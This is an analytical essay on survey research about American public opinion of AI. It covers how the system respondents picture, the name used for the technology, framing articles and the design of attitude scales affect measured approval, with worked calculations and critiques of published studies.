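Here T is the percentage of the whole sample that agrees with a statement, s₁ is the share of respondents who have the first picture in mind, a₁ is the percentage of those respondents who agree, and so on for the other pictures. Every respondent has to belong to exactly one group. If respondents are grouped by the kind of system they picture, the shares make up the referent mix.

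For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven surveyed 500 American adults, a sample matched to the census, on 30 October 2025. It asked whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", a question from the polling company Ipsos. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been picturing. Second Raven ran the study itself and published it in an online newsletter, without naming the researchers or explaining how it recruited the sample, so its figures deserve less trust than those of an established pollster.

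Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. Second Raven divided respondents by whether they had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, or had also considered society, for instance job losses and privacy. The second group made up 36% of the sample, which leaves 64% for the first. Among those who thought only about individual effects, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among those who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The totals are therefore:

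Agree: 0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31 = 39.7 + 11.2 ≈ 50.8%

Disagree: 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 39 = 6.4 + 14.0 = 20.4%

Rounding in the published figures is enough to explain why the first result is nearer to 51% than to 50%.

The match shows only that the figures are consistent with each other. The formula would also work if Second Raven had divided people by star sign, but then about half of each group would presumably have agreed. The notable result is the 31-point gap in agreement between the two groups, which is far too large to be chance with about 320 people in one and 180 in the other.

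Second Raven found that whether people judged AI by its effects on individuals alone or on society too mattered more than which AI they pictured. Most respondents mainly had ChatGPT or a similar generative tool in mind. Some pictured something else, such as a fitness tracker, a search algorithm or a virtual assistant, and some had only an abstract or futuristic idea. Second Raven published no agreement rates for these groups, so the size of the difference between them is unknown. But if most people picture similar software, a large gap in their answers must come from other differences. A pollster who recorded only what people pictured would have put the woman with the landlord and the man with the nephew in the same group.

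### Whether the thought comes before the answer

Second Raven overstates its result when it says that respondents' conclusions were "determined entirely" by what they were thinking about, since 31% of those who considered society still agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. These thoughts may not have determined the answers at all, because the interviewer asked about them only after people had answered. Someone who has just said that AI does more harm than good may look for a reason that sounds serious enough, and so mention job losses rather than a bad playlist.

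Zaller and Feldman's data offer a rough check on whether explanations are made up after the answer. They asked about three political issues and had some people explain their thoughts just after answering and others just before. Thoughts given afterwards correlated with the answers at about 0.70 on average, and thoughts given beforehand at about 0.40. Some of the difference could come from people justifying their answers, but Zaller and Feldman attributed much of it to errors in coding the answers. The people who explained their thoughts first also had to comment on both sides of the issue, which probably weakened the correlation. Even so, a correlation of 0.40 suggests that the explanations were not all made up afterwards.

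A correlation between respondents' thoughts and their answers doesn't show that the thoughts caused the answers, as Zaller and Feldman acknowledge. Distrust of large companies may lead someone both to mention the power of technology firms and to dislike AI. Someone who rarely uses AI has few personal benefits to report, so she is more likely to talk about society, but she might be sceptical of AI whatever came to mind.

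Zaller and Feldman note that other psychologists have argued that people may also recall and report an opinion they formed long ago. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked largely the same panel of American adults in early spring and again in summer what impact AI would have on the country over ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Their two answers correlated at 0.64, about as strongly as their two reports of how often they used AI (0.66). That is quite stable for an opinion supposedly formed on the spot. But Schwarz points out that people will keep constructing the same opinion if the same things keep coming to mind, and he doubts that any experiment could distinguish a stored attitude from a constructed one.

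It is easier to test whether a picture changes the answer. Researchers can randomly assign people to think about different things before asking the question, much as the experiments on Powell and the disgraced politician did. Second Raven let respondents think of whatever they liked, so its two groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

This matters for its forecast that approval of AI will fall as more Americans weigh the effects on society. Under the formula, if the share considering those effects rose from 36% to 50% and each group kept its rate of agreement, total agreement would fall from about 51% to 46.5%. But people who already like AI might start considering its effects on society and still like it. Agreement among those who consider society would then rise, and the total might hardly change.

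### Ratings of particular kinds of AI

People rate some kinds of AI better than others. In YouGov's August 2023 poll, a majority of Americans expected translation tools to do society more good than harm. Opinions of the other technologies on the list were mixed, and driverless cars, customer-support chatbots and facial recognition got the lowest ratings. So someone who pictures a translation app would probably sound more positive about AI than someone who pictures a police camera.

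AI in general got 37% negative and 21% positive ratings, slightly worse than some of the specific technologies. Schwarz and Bless describe a similar pattern in politics, where Americans distrust Congress but trust their own representative. They suggest that people remember a few extreme cases of dishonesty, count these against Congress as a whole, and then find their own representative honest by comparison. Stories about killer robots or mass unemployment might likewise lower ratings of AI in general while making a translation app seem harmless. Another, simpler explanation is that a short list of familiar products leaves out autonomous weapons and other things that people may dread when a pollster says "AI".

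The Annenberg Public Policy Center found even larger differences when it asked what impact AI would have on thirteen areas of life, some in its spring survey and the others in summer. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one, a net rating of +41. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one, for a net of −63. The questions named areas of life, not kinds of AI system, so the results show how much the same public's ratings can vary with the effect people are asked to consider.

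The thirteen net ratings average −26. When the centre asked about AI's impact on the country, the net rating was −25 in spring and about −21 in summer. The similarity would make sense if people answered the general question by averaging particular effects. But the evidence is weak, because the centre chose the thirteen areas, and a list with more areas like science and fewer like privacy would have given a higher average.

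Heavy users of AI, who had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, were as negative about privacy in summer as people who had not used it at all (69% and 68%), and about as pessimistic about jobs. But they were evenly divided on AI's impact on the country (29% positive, 29% negative), while non-users were negative by 54% to 9%. Heavy users seem to share some of the main worries but see more benefits to weigh against them. For example, 44% of them expected AI to help education, compared with 14% of non-users.

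### Ipsos, Pew and five surveys from 2026

Second Raven conducted its study because two well-known polls from 2025 seemed to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and 41% disagreed. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

The two results can both be right. A nurse may think the software in her hospital does more good than harm and still feel uneasy about where AI is heading. Ipsos asked about products and services, which probably reminded people of things they had chosen to use, whereas Pew asked about feelings and offered a middle option to people who were torn.

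Second Raven claims to explain the contradiction, but it used only the Ipsos question. To show that Pew's respondents answered differently because they were thinking more about society, it would have needed to include Pew's question too and compare what people said they had in mind for each.

Second Raven's results don't match those of Ipsos very well either. Agreement exceeded disagreement by 30 points in Second Raven's survey, but by only one point in the Ipsos poll. By the formula, agreement would fall to the Ipsos figure of 42% if about 65% of Second Raven's respondents had considered society. But disagreement would then be only 29%, far below the 41% that Ipsos found, so scope alone can't explain the difference between the surveys. The answer options may also have differed, since 83% of people agreed or disagreed in the Ipsos poll and only 70% did in Second Raven's.

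More recent polls agree more on the direction of opinion. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from that year, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, Annenberg and Ipsos, and all found more negative than positive views of AI. He used only probability samples because polls of volunteers can be very inaccurate. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample.

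Roser's comparison is good evidence that pollsters can't get whatever result they want by rewording the question. But the negative lead varied widely. It was 43 points in Pew's survey (52% to 9%) and 21 points in the Quinnipiac poll, where 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% more good. Annenberg's lead was about the same as Quinnipiac's. Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, and fewer then give a positive one.

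The five surveys could agree even if people's answers depend on what they picture. All five sampled the same population between March and October 2026, so their respondents probably had roughly the same mix of pictures in mind. If most of the common pictures attract more negative views than positive ones, the overall result will be negative almost regardless of how the question is worded.

The surveys may also have led people to picture similar things. Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the country and Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and in Second Raven's study, thinking about society as a whole went with more negative answers. But Pew asked about daily life and got a more negative result than Annenberg, which is hard to explain if personal questions always make people think of AI's benefits. The comparison leaves out the 2025 Ipsos question about products and services,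 so it doesn't show whether that wording would still produce a near tie.

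## Experiments that change the name of the technology

Ipsos and Pew got different answers from Americans in 2025, but their questions differed in so many ways that no one can say which difference mattered. A wording experiment can isolate the effect of the name by describing the same technology to everyone but calling it "artificial intelligence" for some people and "an algorithm" or "a robot" for others.

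Two older comparisons show how much a name can change survey answers. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. In 1984, about 25% of those asked about "welfare" said it spent too little, compared with about 64% of those asked about "assistance to the poor". The effect is smaller for "global warming" and "climate change". The psychologists Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2011 that 68% of Americans asked about global warming believed it was happening, compared with 74% of those asked about climate change. Nearly all of that gap came from Republicans (44% against 60%), while about 87% of Democrats said yes to either. The two questions differed in more than the name, since one mentioned a temperature "going up" and the other a temperature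 "changing".

Most experiments on AI use rating scales instead of percentages, so comparing them with the welfare and climate experiments requires a common unit. One such unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. If opinions follow a bell curve, the welfare gap is about one standard deviation, the Republican gap about 0.4, and the climate gap for all Americans about 0.2.

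### Ten names and no description

The most thorough experiment on names for AI compared ten terms that earlier researchers had used for software that makes or supports decisions. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two studies with volunteers from the Prolific website, most of them British. In the first, each of 397 people saw one term, with no explanation of what the system did, and rated it on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for seven of the terms, leaving out "automated system", "technical system" and "decision support system".

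| Term | Familiar | Tangible | Complex | Controllable | Human-like | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Algorithm | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Computer | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Computer program | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Machine learning | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Robot | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
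| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Variation explained by the term | 44% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 14% | 18% |

The last row gives the share of the total variation in people's ratings that the choice of term explains. Chance alone would produce about 2% with ten groups of this size, so the term affected ratings of every property. The 44% for familiarity is unsurprising, because people encounter computers more often than statistical models. The term affected ratings of complexity least. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "computer" or "automated system" but about as complex as "algorithm".

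People gave "artificial intelligence" the highest rating for human-like qualities, but that rating was only 2.4, meaning they still tended to disagree that it had intentions, beliefs or feelings. They saw robots as less human-like than AI and easier to control, which suggests that many of them were picturing a more ordinary machine than the robots of science fiction.

The tangibility scale comes closest to measuring what people picture. People reported whether they had "a clear picture in mind" when they thought of the term, and whether the thing had a shape. AI averaged just below the midpoint, well behind "computer" and "robot". The term seems to leave many people without a definite image when they aren't told what the system does. The study predates ChatGPT, however, and someone today might clearly picture a chat window and still say that AI has no shape.

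The same people then judged whether the system would do thirteen tasks better or worse than a human. The name made no detectable difference to these ratings. On a five-point scale, the two terms furthest apart differed by less than 0.2 points, while the best-rated task (predicting the weather) and the worst (diagnosing mental illness) differed by about 1.8. With about 40 people for each term, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point between terms, but not one as large as the gap between those tasks.

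Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare a system with a human, they may take every term to mean "not a human". Another possible reason is that the tasks gave people something specific to picture. Someone asked whether "artificial intelligence" can read an X-ray will think of X-ray software, and so will someone asked about "a computer program".

### Trust and fairness at work

The second study used six of the terms in two short stories about a worker called Chris. In one, the system analyses the content and tone of his customer service calls and evaluates his performance. In the other, it uses data on past breakdowns to decide which machine part he should check in a factory. Another group read that a human manager made the decision. The 622 participants rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

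| Who or what decides | Fairness, rating calls | Trust, rating calls | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Computer program | 3.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Automated system | 3.4 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Robot | 3.4 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Algorithm | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
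| A manager | 5.8 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

In the call centre, "artificial intelligence" was the worst name for the system. Changing it to "sophisticated statistical model" raised trust by 1.2 points, or about one standard deviation, which is as large as the welfare effect. Part of that increase may come from the word "sophisticated", which praises the system. Changing "artificial intelligence" to "algorithm", which adds no praise, raised both trust and perceived fairness by just under half a standard deviation, similar to the effect of "climate change" on Republicans.

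In the factory story, "statistical model" came last for trust, below "AI". Langer and colleagues write that "algorithm" and "statistical model" improved trust and fairness overall, but the coefficients they rely on apply only to the call centre. Averaged over both stories, "algorithm" scored only about 0.2 points higher than "artificial intelligence" on trust. They tentatively suggest that people pay more attention to the name when they already dislike what the system does. That would fit the ratings, which were widely spread for the call centre and narrowly spread for the factory.

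The task again mattered more than the name. Moving AI from the call centre to the factory raised its fairness rating by 2.6 points and trust by 2.5, at least twice as much as the best change of name. The names made no detectable difference on a seven-item scale of procedural justice, which included questions about whether the procedure was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. Averaging several questions may cancel out a word's effect on any one of them. The items may also have been too specific, since "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" give equally little reason to think that Chris can appeal.

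The stories came from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, which found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. The new study had the same result when the system was called a "computer program" or "robot". With the other four terms, people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of term can decide whether a study replicates, but their evidence is less convincing than it sounds. "Algorithm" was Lee's own term and it failed to reproduce her result, so the two studies must differ in something besides the name. The gap in trust between system and manager was also significant for "AI" (0.44 points) but not for "robot" (0.24), and groups of about 45 people are too small to show that those two gaps differ.

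### Whether AI or robots need careful management

Zhang and Dafoe ran a simpler experiment in their 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. They asked one group whether "AI" requires careful management, another about "robots" and a third about "AI and robots". On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), the averages were 1.49, 1.40 and 1.46, respectively. If the name had no effect, differences at least this large would still turn up in about 15% of such experiments (F(2, 1997) = 1.92, p = 0.146).

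Americans may feel differently about AI and robots in ways this question could not detect. About 82% agreed that the technology needs careful management, and 6% disagreed. Someone who already totally agrees about AI cannot express greater worry about robots. Agreement also doesn't show whether a person likes the technology, because people want careful management of medicines and airliners too. In a European survey with the same statement, agreement ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands.

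Agreement with an item like this can fall if the name makes a technology sound harmless, as it surely would have if the third group had read about "spreadsheets". Agreement can also rise, since the 30% of Americans who chose "tend to agree" could have moved to "totally agree". The experiment was large enough that a gap of more than about 0.2 points between "AI" and "robots" is unlikely. So the name has at most a small effect on whether people want careful management, but it could still have a large effect on how much people fear or like the technology.

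### Police, hospitals and dating

In other experiments, researchers mention AI to one group and something else, or nothing, to another. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, adapted the General Social Survey's questions about confidence in institutions. Between July 2020 and April 2021, they asked separate samples, usually of 600 to 900 people, how much they trusted those in charge of an institution to do what is best for society. Some read about "American police precincts" and others about precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems".

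On a seven-point scale, AI lowered trust in the police by 0.80 points, in companies by 0.42 and in hospitals by 0.36, but raised trust in government agencies by about 0.2. If the term lowered trust by a fixed amount, all four institutions should have lost about the same. Respondents may have used the institution to work out which AI the question meant, picturing face recognition for the police and software that reads scans for hospitals. Collins and Jones gave no definition and accept that people may have had different things in mind. However, government agencies also started with the lowest level of trust (3.05), so it had less room to fall.

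The comparison group read about no technology, so these falls don't isolate the effect of the name. A better comparison is with the respondents who read about "machine learning algorithms". That phrase lowered trust by 0.55 points for the police and 0.28 for companies. The difference between the two names was about 0.25 points for the police and 0.13 for companies, a third or less of the falls above. If answers varied by around two points, as is common on such scales, the police difference is near the limit of what chance could produce and the company difference is well within it.

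Trust in companies fell even further, by 0.46 points, when respondents read that the companies used implicit bias training, which is meant to make staff aware of their unconscious prejudices. Some of the drop in trust over AI may therefore be a reaction to institutions adopting anything controversial.

The gaps are larger in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), but the comparison is less exact. In spring 2024, 1,491 Americans in a probability sample each read three short news excerpts, either all about AI or all about other science. Trust was lower for the AI advances by 0.75 standard deviations in linguistics, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

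But the excerpts described different things. For dating, the AI group read about chatbots such as Replika that people have relationships with, while the science group read about the brain chemistry of romantic love. A person can distrust Replika and accept a finding about oxytocin without having any view of AI in general. The medical excerpts were the most closely matched, and they produced by far the smallest gap. One covered software that detects cervical cancer, and the other covered an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer. To test the effect of the name alone, Nikolova and Angrisani would have had to describe the cancer software to everyone and call it AI for only half of them.

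### Newer names

Chatbots are now what Americans most often think of first, so it matters whether the word itself has an effect. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) compared "chatbot" with "algorithm" in two studies, with 115 and 568 participants. The tasks were predicting stock prices and judging romantic attraction. People preferred the "algorithm" and followed its advice more closely.

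The second result is valuable because it concerns behaviour. The researchers measured "weight of advice", or how far people move from their first guess towards the advice they get. Someone who guesses that a share will cost $100, hears "$120" and settles on $110 has moved halfway and scores 0.5. The preference for "algorithm" held for both tasks, although romance is more subjective than share prices.

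Poll respondents may view "chatbots" less favorably than "algorithms", even where both words could describe the same software. Experiments comparing "AI" with "generative AI" or "AI agent" are hard to find, although companies and pollsters now use all three terms. Testing "AI agent" would be especially useful because so few people think of agents unprompted.

Older French evidence also suggests that familiar words affect how people feel about a technology. In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud–Redon (2020) collected words related to AI from 705 people, then tested how the words affected anxiety in 552 others. People viewed computers more favourably than robots or "new technologies". This matches the British ratings, in which "computer" was the most familiar and most controllable of the ten terms. But the summary of the French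 experiment gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the difference would matter in a poll.

### Articles for and against AI

Stressing a technology's benefits or risks, known as emphasis framing, can change survey answers even when the technology's name stays the same. An American experiment measured this effect in May 2024. All of the roughly 3,000 respondents read the same one-sentence definition of AI. One group then went straight to the questions, another first read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and a third first read a matching article on its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education.

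On a seven-point scale, the favourable article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points and the unfavourable one lowered them by 0.80. The unfavourable article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the favourable one had no clear effect on it. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply that test to the group that read no article. That group may therefore have included more careless respondents, though this is unlikely to explain differences this large.

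Every group read the same definition of "artificial intelligence" and judged something called by that name. The articles gave reasons, such as better diagnoses or more surveillance, that could have changed the answer of a reader who pictured ChatGPT throughout. They also mentioned face recognition, so some readers may have switched from picturing a chatbot to picturing a police camera. The researchers did not ask readers what they pictured, so the result fits either explanation.

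Shorter messages have less effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave people a single sentence about AI's promise or its dangers. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the alarming one and 58% with neither. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025), brief framing also had little effect on trust, which depended more on the system's task and where it was used. People trusted AI more in insurance and health care than in personal relationships, and rated recommendation systems more highly than generative ones.

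### Which answers depend on the name

The name of a technology matters most when respondents have little other information. If they aren't told what the technology does, its name strongly affects how familiar and tangible it seems. General poll questions about "AI" are similar because they rarely describe a system. In some settings, the name also affects how much respondents trust the technology and how fair they think it is. These effects range from almost nothing to a full standard deviation, and the largest come from a use of software that people already dislike.

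By contrast, the experiments found that the name had no clear effect on answers about whether a system can outperform a human at a given task, whether a decision procedure is just, or whether the technology needs careful management. The first two questions are specific enough for people to answer without relying much on the term. People agree so readily that the technology needs careful management that the name has little room to change their answers. A poll on regulation may therefore give similar results for "AI" and "robots" even when a poll on trust would not.

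The climate example suggests caution about these null results, because its small overall effect hid a large one among Republicans. An experiment with 40 or 45 people per term is too small to show whether the name "AI" has different effects on, say, older people who think of robots and younger people who think of chatbots.

### Why a new answer does not prove a new picture

A word can carry approval or disapproval of its own, as "welfare" does, so a label effect doesn't prove that people pictured something else. In the story about Chris's calls, everyone read the same account of what the system did, yet the name changed how much they trusted it. "Statistical model" may suggest careful work with data, while "artificial intelligence" may suggest hype or a loss of human control.

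A new name can lower total approval by changing what respondents picture or by making them less favorable to what they already pictured, and the total alone doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose that when a pollster says "AI", 60% of respondents picture chatbots and half of them approve, while 40% picture robots and 30% of them approve. Total approval is 42%. The pollster then says "intelligent machines" to a similar sample, and approval drops to 34%. This would happen if only 20% now pictured chatbots and 80% pictured robots, with approval within each group unchanged. It would also happen if the same shares pictured chatbots and robots as before, but approval within each group fell by eight percentage points.

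A null result is just as ambiguous, because respondents can picture different machines and still give the same answer. When Zhang and Dafoe asked which products use a given technology, far more people named industrial robots when asked about "robotics" than when asked about "AI". Respondents very probably also pictured different machines for "AI" and "robots" in the question on careful management, but they wanted both kinds managed carefully.

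Asking people what they pictured would help. Langer and colleagues asked participants what the term meant to them and, in the first study, asked for an example, but left the answers out of their paper. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) compares people's definitions of AI before and after they read new explanations of it, and 21% said their understanding had changed. Even with such answers, researchers couldn't simply compare the people who pictured a chatbot under each name, because someone who hears "robot" and thinks of ChatGPT is probably unusual in other ways.

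A cleaner test would randomly assign each person a picture and, separately, a name for the technology. Bingaman and colleagues varied only the picture, showing people images of virtual assistants, personal robots or frightening AIs from films while calling all of them AI. If a study using those images also varied the name, and people who had seen the same virtual assistant trusted it less as "AI" than as "a computer program", that would be good evidence that the word has an effect of its own.

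## Whether AI attitude scales measure one thing

One odd word or a moment's inattention can distort the answer to a single question, so psychologists prefer to measure an attitude with a scale, which combines ratings of several statements on one topic into a score. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, found 51 studies published since 2022 that developed, translated or tested a scale of attitudes to AI. Some of the scales cover AI in general and others only nursing, engineering or defence, and they divide the attitude into one to six parts. Even scales with the same number of parts can have little in common. For example, one separates positive from negative attitudes, while another separates clinical benefits from effects on operations and staff.

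Adding up many ratings cancels out random errors but not the effect of a picture that stays in a respondent's mind from the first statement to the last.

### Building and checking a scale

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context* quotes two of them, "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence" and "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence". *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* quotes a third, "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Researchers reverse the ratings of the eight unfavourable statements, so that a high number always means a favourable attitude.

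Schepman and Rodway (2020), in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, used factor analysis to find out which statements belonged together. This method looks for a few underlying variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations between all pairs of statements. If people who find AI sinister also tend to shiver at its future uses, but neither answer helps much to predict whether they see beneficial applications, the first two statements probably share a factor that the third does not. A statement's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Schepman and Rodway found one factor for positive attitudes and one for negative attitudes, so the scale gives each person two scores.

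Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, objected that acceptance and fear may just be opposite ends of one attitude. Their own scale, ATTARI-12, has twelve statements that produce a single score. Half are favourable and half unfavourable, and equal numbers cover thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour. Examples are "AI will make this world a better place", "I look forward to future AI developments" and "I would rather choose a technology with AI than one without it". Respondents first read a short primer on AI, which Stein and colleagues regard as part of the scale.

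Researchers also check internal consistency, or how closely the answers to different statements agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form depends on only two things, the number of statements (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Most researchers accept an alpha of 0.70 or more. ATTARI-12 reached 0.93 among 490 Americans, which for twelve statements implies an average correlation of about 0.53. Because alpha rises with the number of statements, a long scale can have a high alpha even if its statements correlate only weakly. A Chinese translation of ATTARI-12 had an alpha of 0.79, which implies an average correlation of only 0.24.

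### Why consistent answers do not reveal the picture

The retired machinist who thinks of a welding robot whenever he hears "AI" would rate all twelve statements with that robot in mind, and the accountant who thinks of ChatGPT would rate them all with ChatGPT in mind. Each person's ratings would agree closely with one another.

Alpha can even rise when respondents picture different things. Suppose everyone in a sample shares the same dislike of robots and the same liking for chatbots. Half of them picture robots and give ratings that average 2, while the other half picture chatbots and average 4. If individual ratings also vary at random with a standard deviation of half a point, any two statements will correlate at 0.80, and twelve of them will have an alpha of 0.98. Factor analysis would find one strong factor, but it would reflect only which machine each person pictured, because everyone's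 attitudes are the same.

Giving people the same scale again later doesn't help much either in showing whether it measures one thing, since answers also stay stable when people picture the same thing each time. When 150 German students filled in ATTARI-12 twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.80, which is a good result for a scale.

As further evidence, Stein and colleagues correlated ATTARI-12 scores with attitudes to particular systems. The scores correlated at 0.68 with attitudes to robots and at 0.60 with attitudes to voice assistants, while those two attitudes correlated with each other at only 0.44. A single general attitude behind all three would explain this pattern well, since it would produce a correlation of about 0.41 (0.68 × 0.60) between the two specific attitudes.

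But a mixture of pictures would explain it nearly as well. If half the participants had pictured robots when answering every statement and the other half had pictured voice assistants, scores in the first half would correlate almost perfectly with attitudes to robots. In the second half, that correlation would be only 0.44, the same as the correlation between the two attitudes. Over the whole sample, scores would correlate with each specific attitude at about 0.72, and somewhat lower after allowing for measurement error. The real figures are close to that. The primer makes such an extreme split unlikely, but the correlations don't rule it out.

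### One factor or two

Stein and colleagues' own data did not fit a single factor well. The one-factor model scored 0.85 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect match between model and data and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Adding a second factor for the unfavourable statements raised the score to 0.98. But the general factor still accounted for 79% of what the statements had in common, so Stein and colleagues concluded that the scale measures essentially one thing.

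Other samples make a single factor harder to accept. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, gave the Chinese version of ATTARI-12 to 920 students at one university. The six favourable statements formed one factor and the six unfavourable statements formed another. The two factors correlated at 0.47 in one half of the sample and 0.61 in the other, well below what two ends of one attitude should produce. Translations of the GAAIS split in the same way. In *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, a single factor had a fit of 0.63, compared with 0.85 for two factors, which rose to 0.93 after some adjustments. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, also found two factors among 3,689 Japanese respondents after dropping one statement.

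One explanation is that some people agree with almost anything and others miss a negative word, so statements worded in the same direction correlate whatever they are about. Another is ambivalence. A person can expect a great deal from AI in medicine and still dread its use in war. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, consider ambivalence an important feature of public opinion that a general scale should capture.

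A third possibility, which these studies did not test, is that the wording of a statement may influence which system people picture. "Beneficial applications" might make someone think of software that reads scans, while shivering at "future uses" might make the same person think of a robot soldier. The positive and negative factors would then partly reflect attitudes to different systems. Researchers could check this simply by asking people, after a few statements of each kind, what they had in mind.

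### When equal attitudes give unequal scores

Comparing two groups requires more than a consistent scale. The statements must also work in the same way for both groups, which is the condition of measurement invariance. Researchers usually test it with an equation for each statement:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is the hidden quantity that the scale is meant to measure, with zero as a neutral reference point. The intercept is the expected answer from someone at zero. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit, and the error is everything specific to that person and statement.

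Researchers then check three levels in turn:

- Configural invariance means that the same statements belong to the same factors in both groups.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal too. It allows researchers to compare relationships, such as whether age predicts the attitude equally well in two countries.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal as well. Only then does a difference in average scores show a difference in average attitudes.

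Scales often pass the second level of measurement invariance but fail the third. *Normal Personality, the Dark Triad, Proactive Attitude and Perceived Employability*, a study of Belgium, Switzerland and Togo unrelated to AI, found this for a scale of how proactive people are. Its results could be used to compare how proactivity relates to other traits in the three countries, but not to rank the countries by proactivity.

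Suppose two groups have identical attitudes, meaning that they would give the same ratings if asked about chatbots and robots separately. One group pictures chatbots when it reads "AI" and the other pictures robots. Both have an average attitude of 0.5, every loading is 0.8, and errors average zero, so the attitude adds an average of 0.4 to each answer. For the chatbot group, every intercept is 3.4.

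| Statement | Chatbot group | Robot group, if the picture affects one statement | Robot group, if it affects all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make the world better | 3.4 + 0.4 = 3.8 | 3.4 + 0.4 = 3.8 | 3.1 + 0.4 = 3.5 |
| I look forward to AI developments | 3.4 + 0.4 = 3.8 | 3.4 + 0.4 = 3.8 | 3.1 + 0.4 = 3.5 |
| I would choose a technology with AI | 3.4 + 0.4 = 3.8 | 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.9 | 3.1 + 0.4 = 3.5 |
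| Average score | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In both versions, the robot group scores 0.3 points lower than the chatbot group, although their attitudes are the same. In the first version, people who picture robots are less willing to buy one but answer the other statements as the chatbot group does. A test of scalar invariance would detect this because the groups differ on only one statement.

In the second version, the test would not detect a problem. If all the answers fall together, the data look exactly as they would if the robot group had a less favourable attitude, of 0.125 instead of 0.5. Invariance tests can therefore detect a picture that affects some statements more than others, but the effect of a picture that affects all statements equally looks like a real difference in opinion.

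### Published tests

Most published tests compare groups within one country. Li and colleagues found that the Chinese ATTARI-12 met all three levels for men and women. *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)* reports a similar result for a four-statement scale given to male and female nurses in Peru.

The Chinese scale did less well at the scalar level when science students were compared with students of the humanities and social sciences. Requiring equal intercepts made the fit significantly worse (p = 0.021), but the comparative fit index fell by only 0.005, within the usual tolerance of 0.01. Li and colleagues call this partial scalar invariance and consider it good enough for cautious comparisons. Both groups had an average score of 3.58, so the weaker invariance mattered little here.

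Tests across countries are harder to find. Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues introduced a five-statement scale in German, Chinese and English in 2020 and found a similar pair of factors, acceptance and fear, in Germany, China and the United Kingdom. This is evidence only of configural invariance, meaning that the statements group into the same factors in each country, and the British sample had 84 people.

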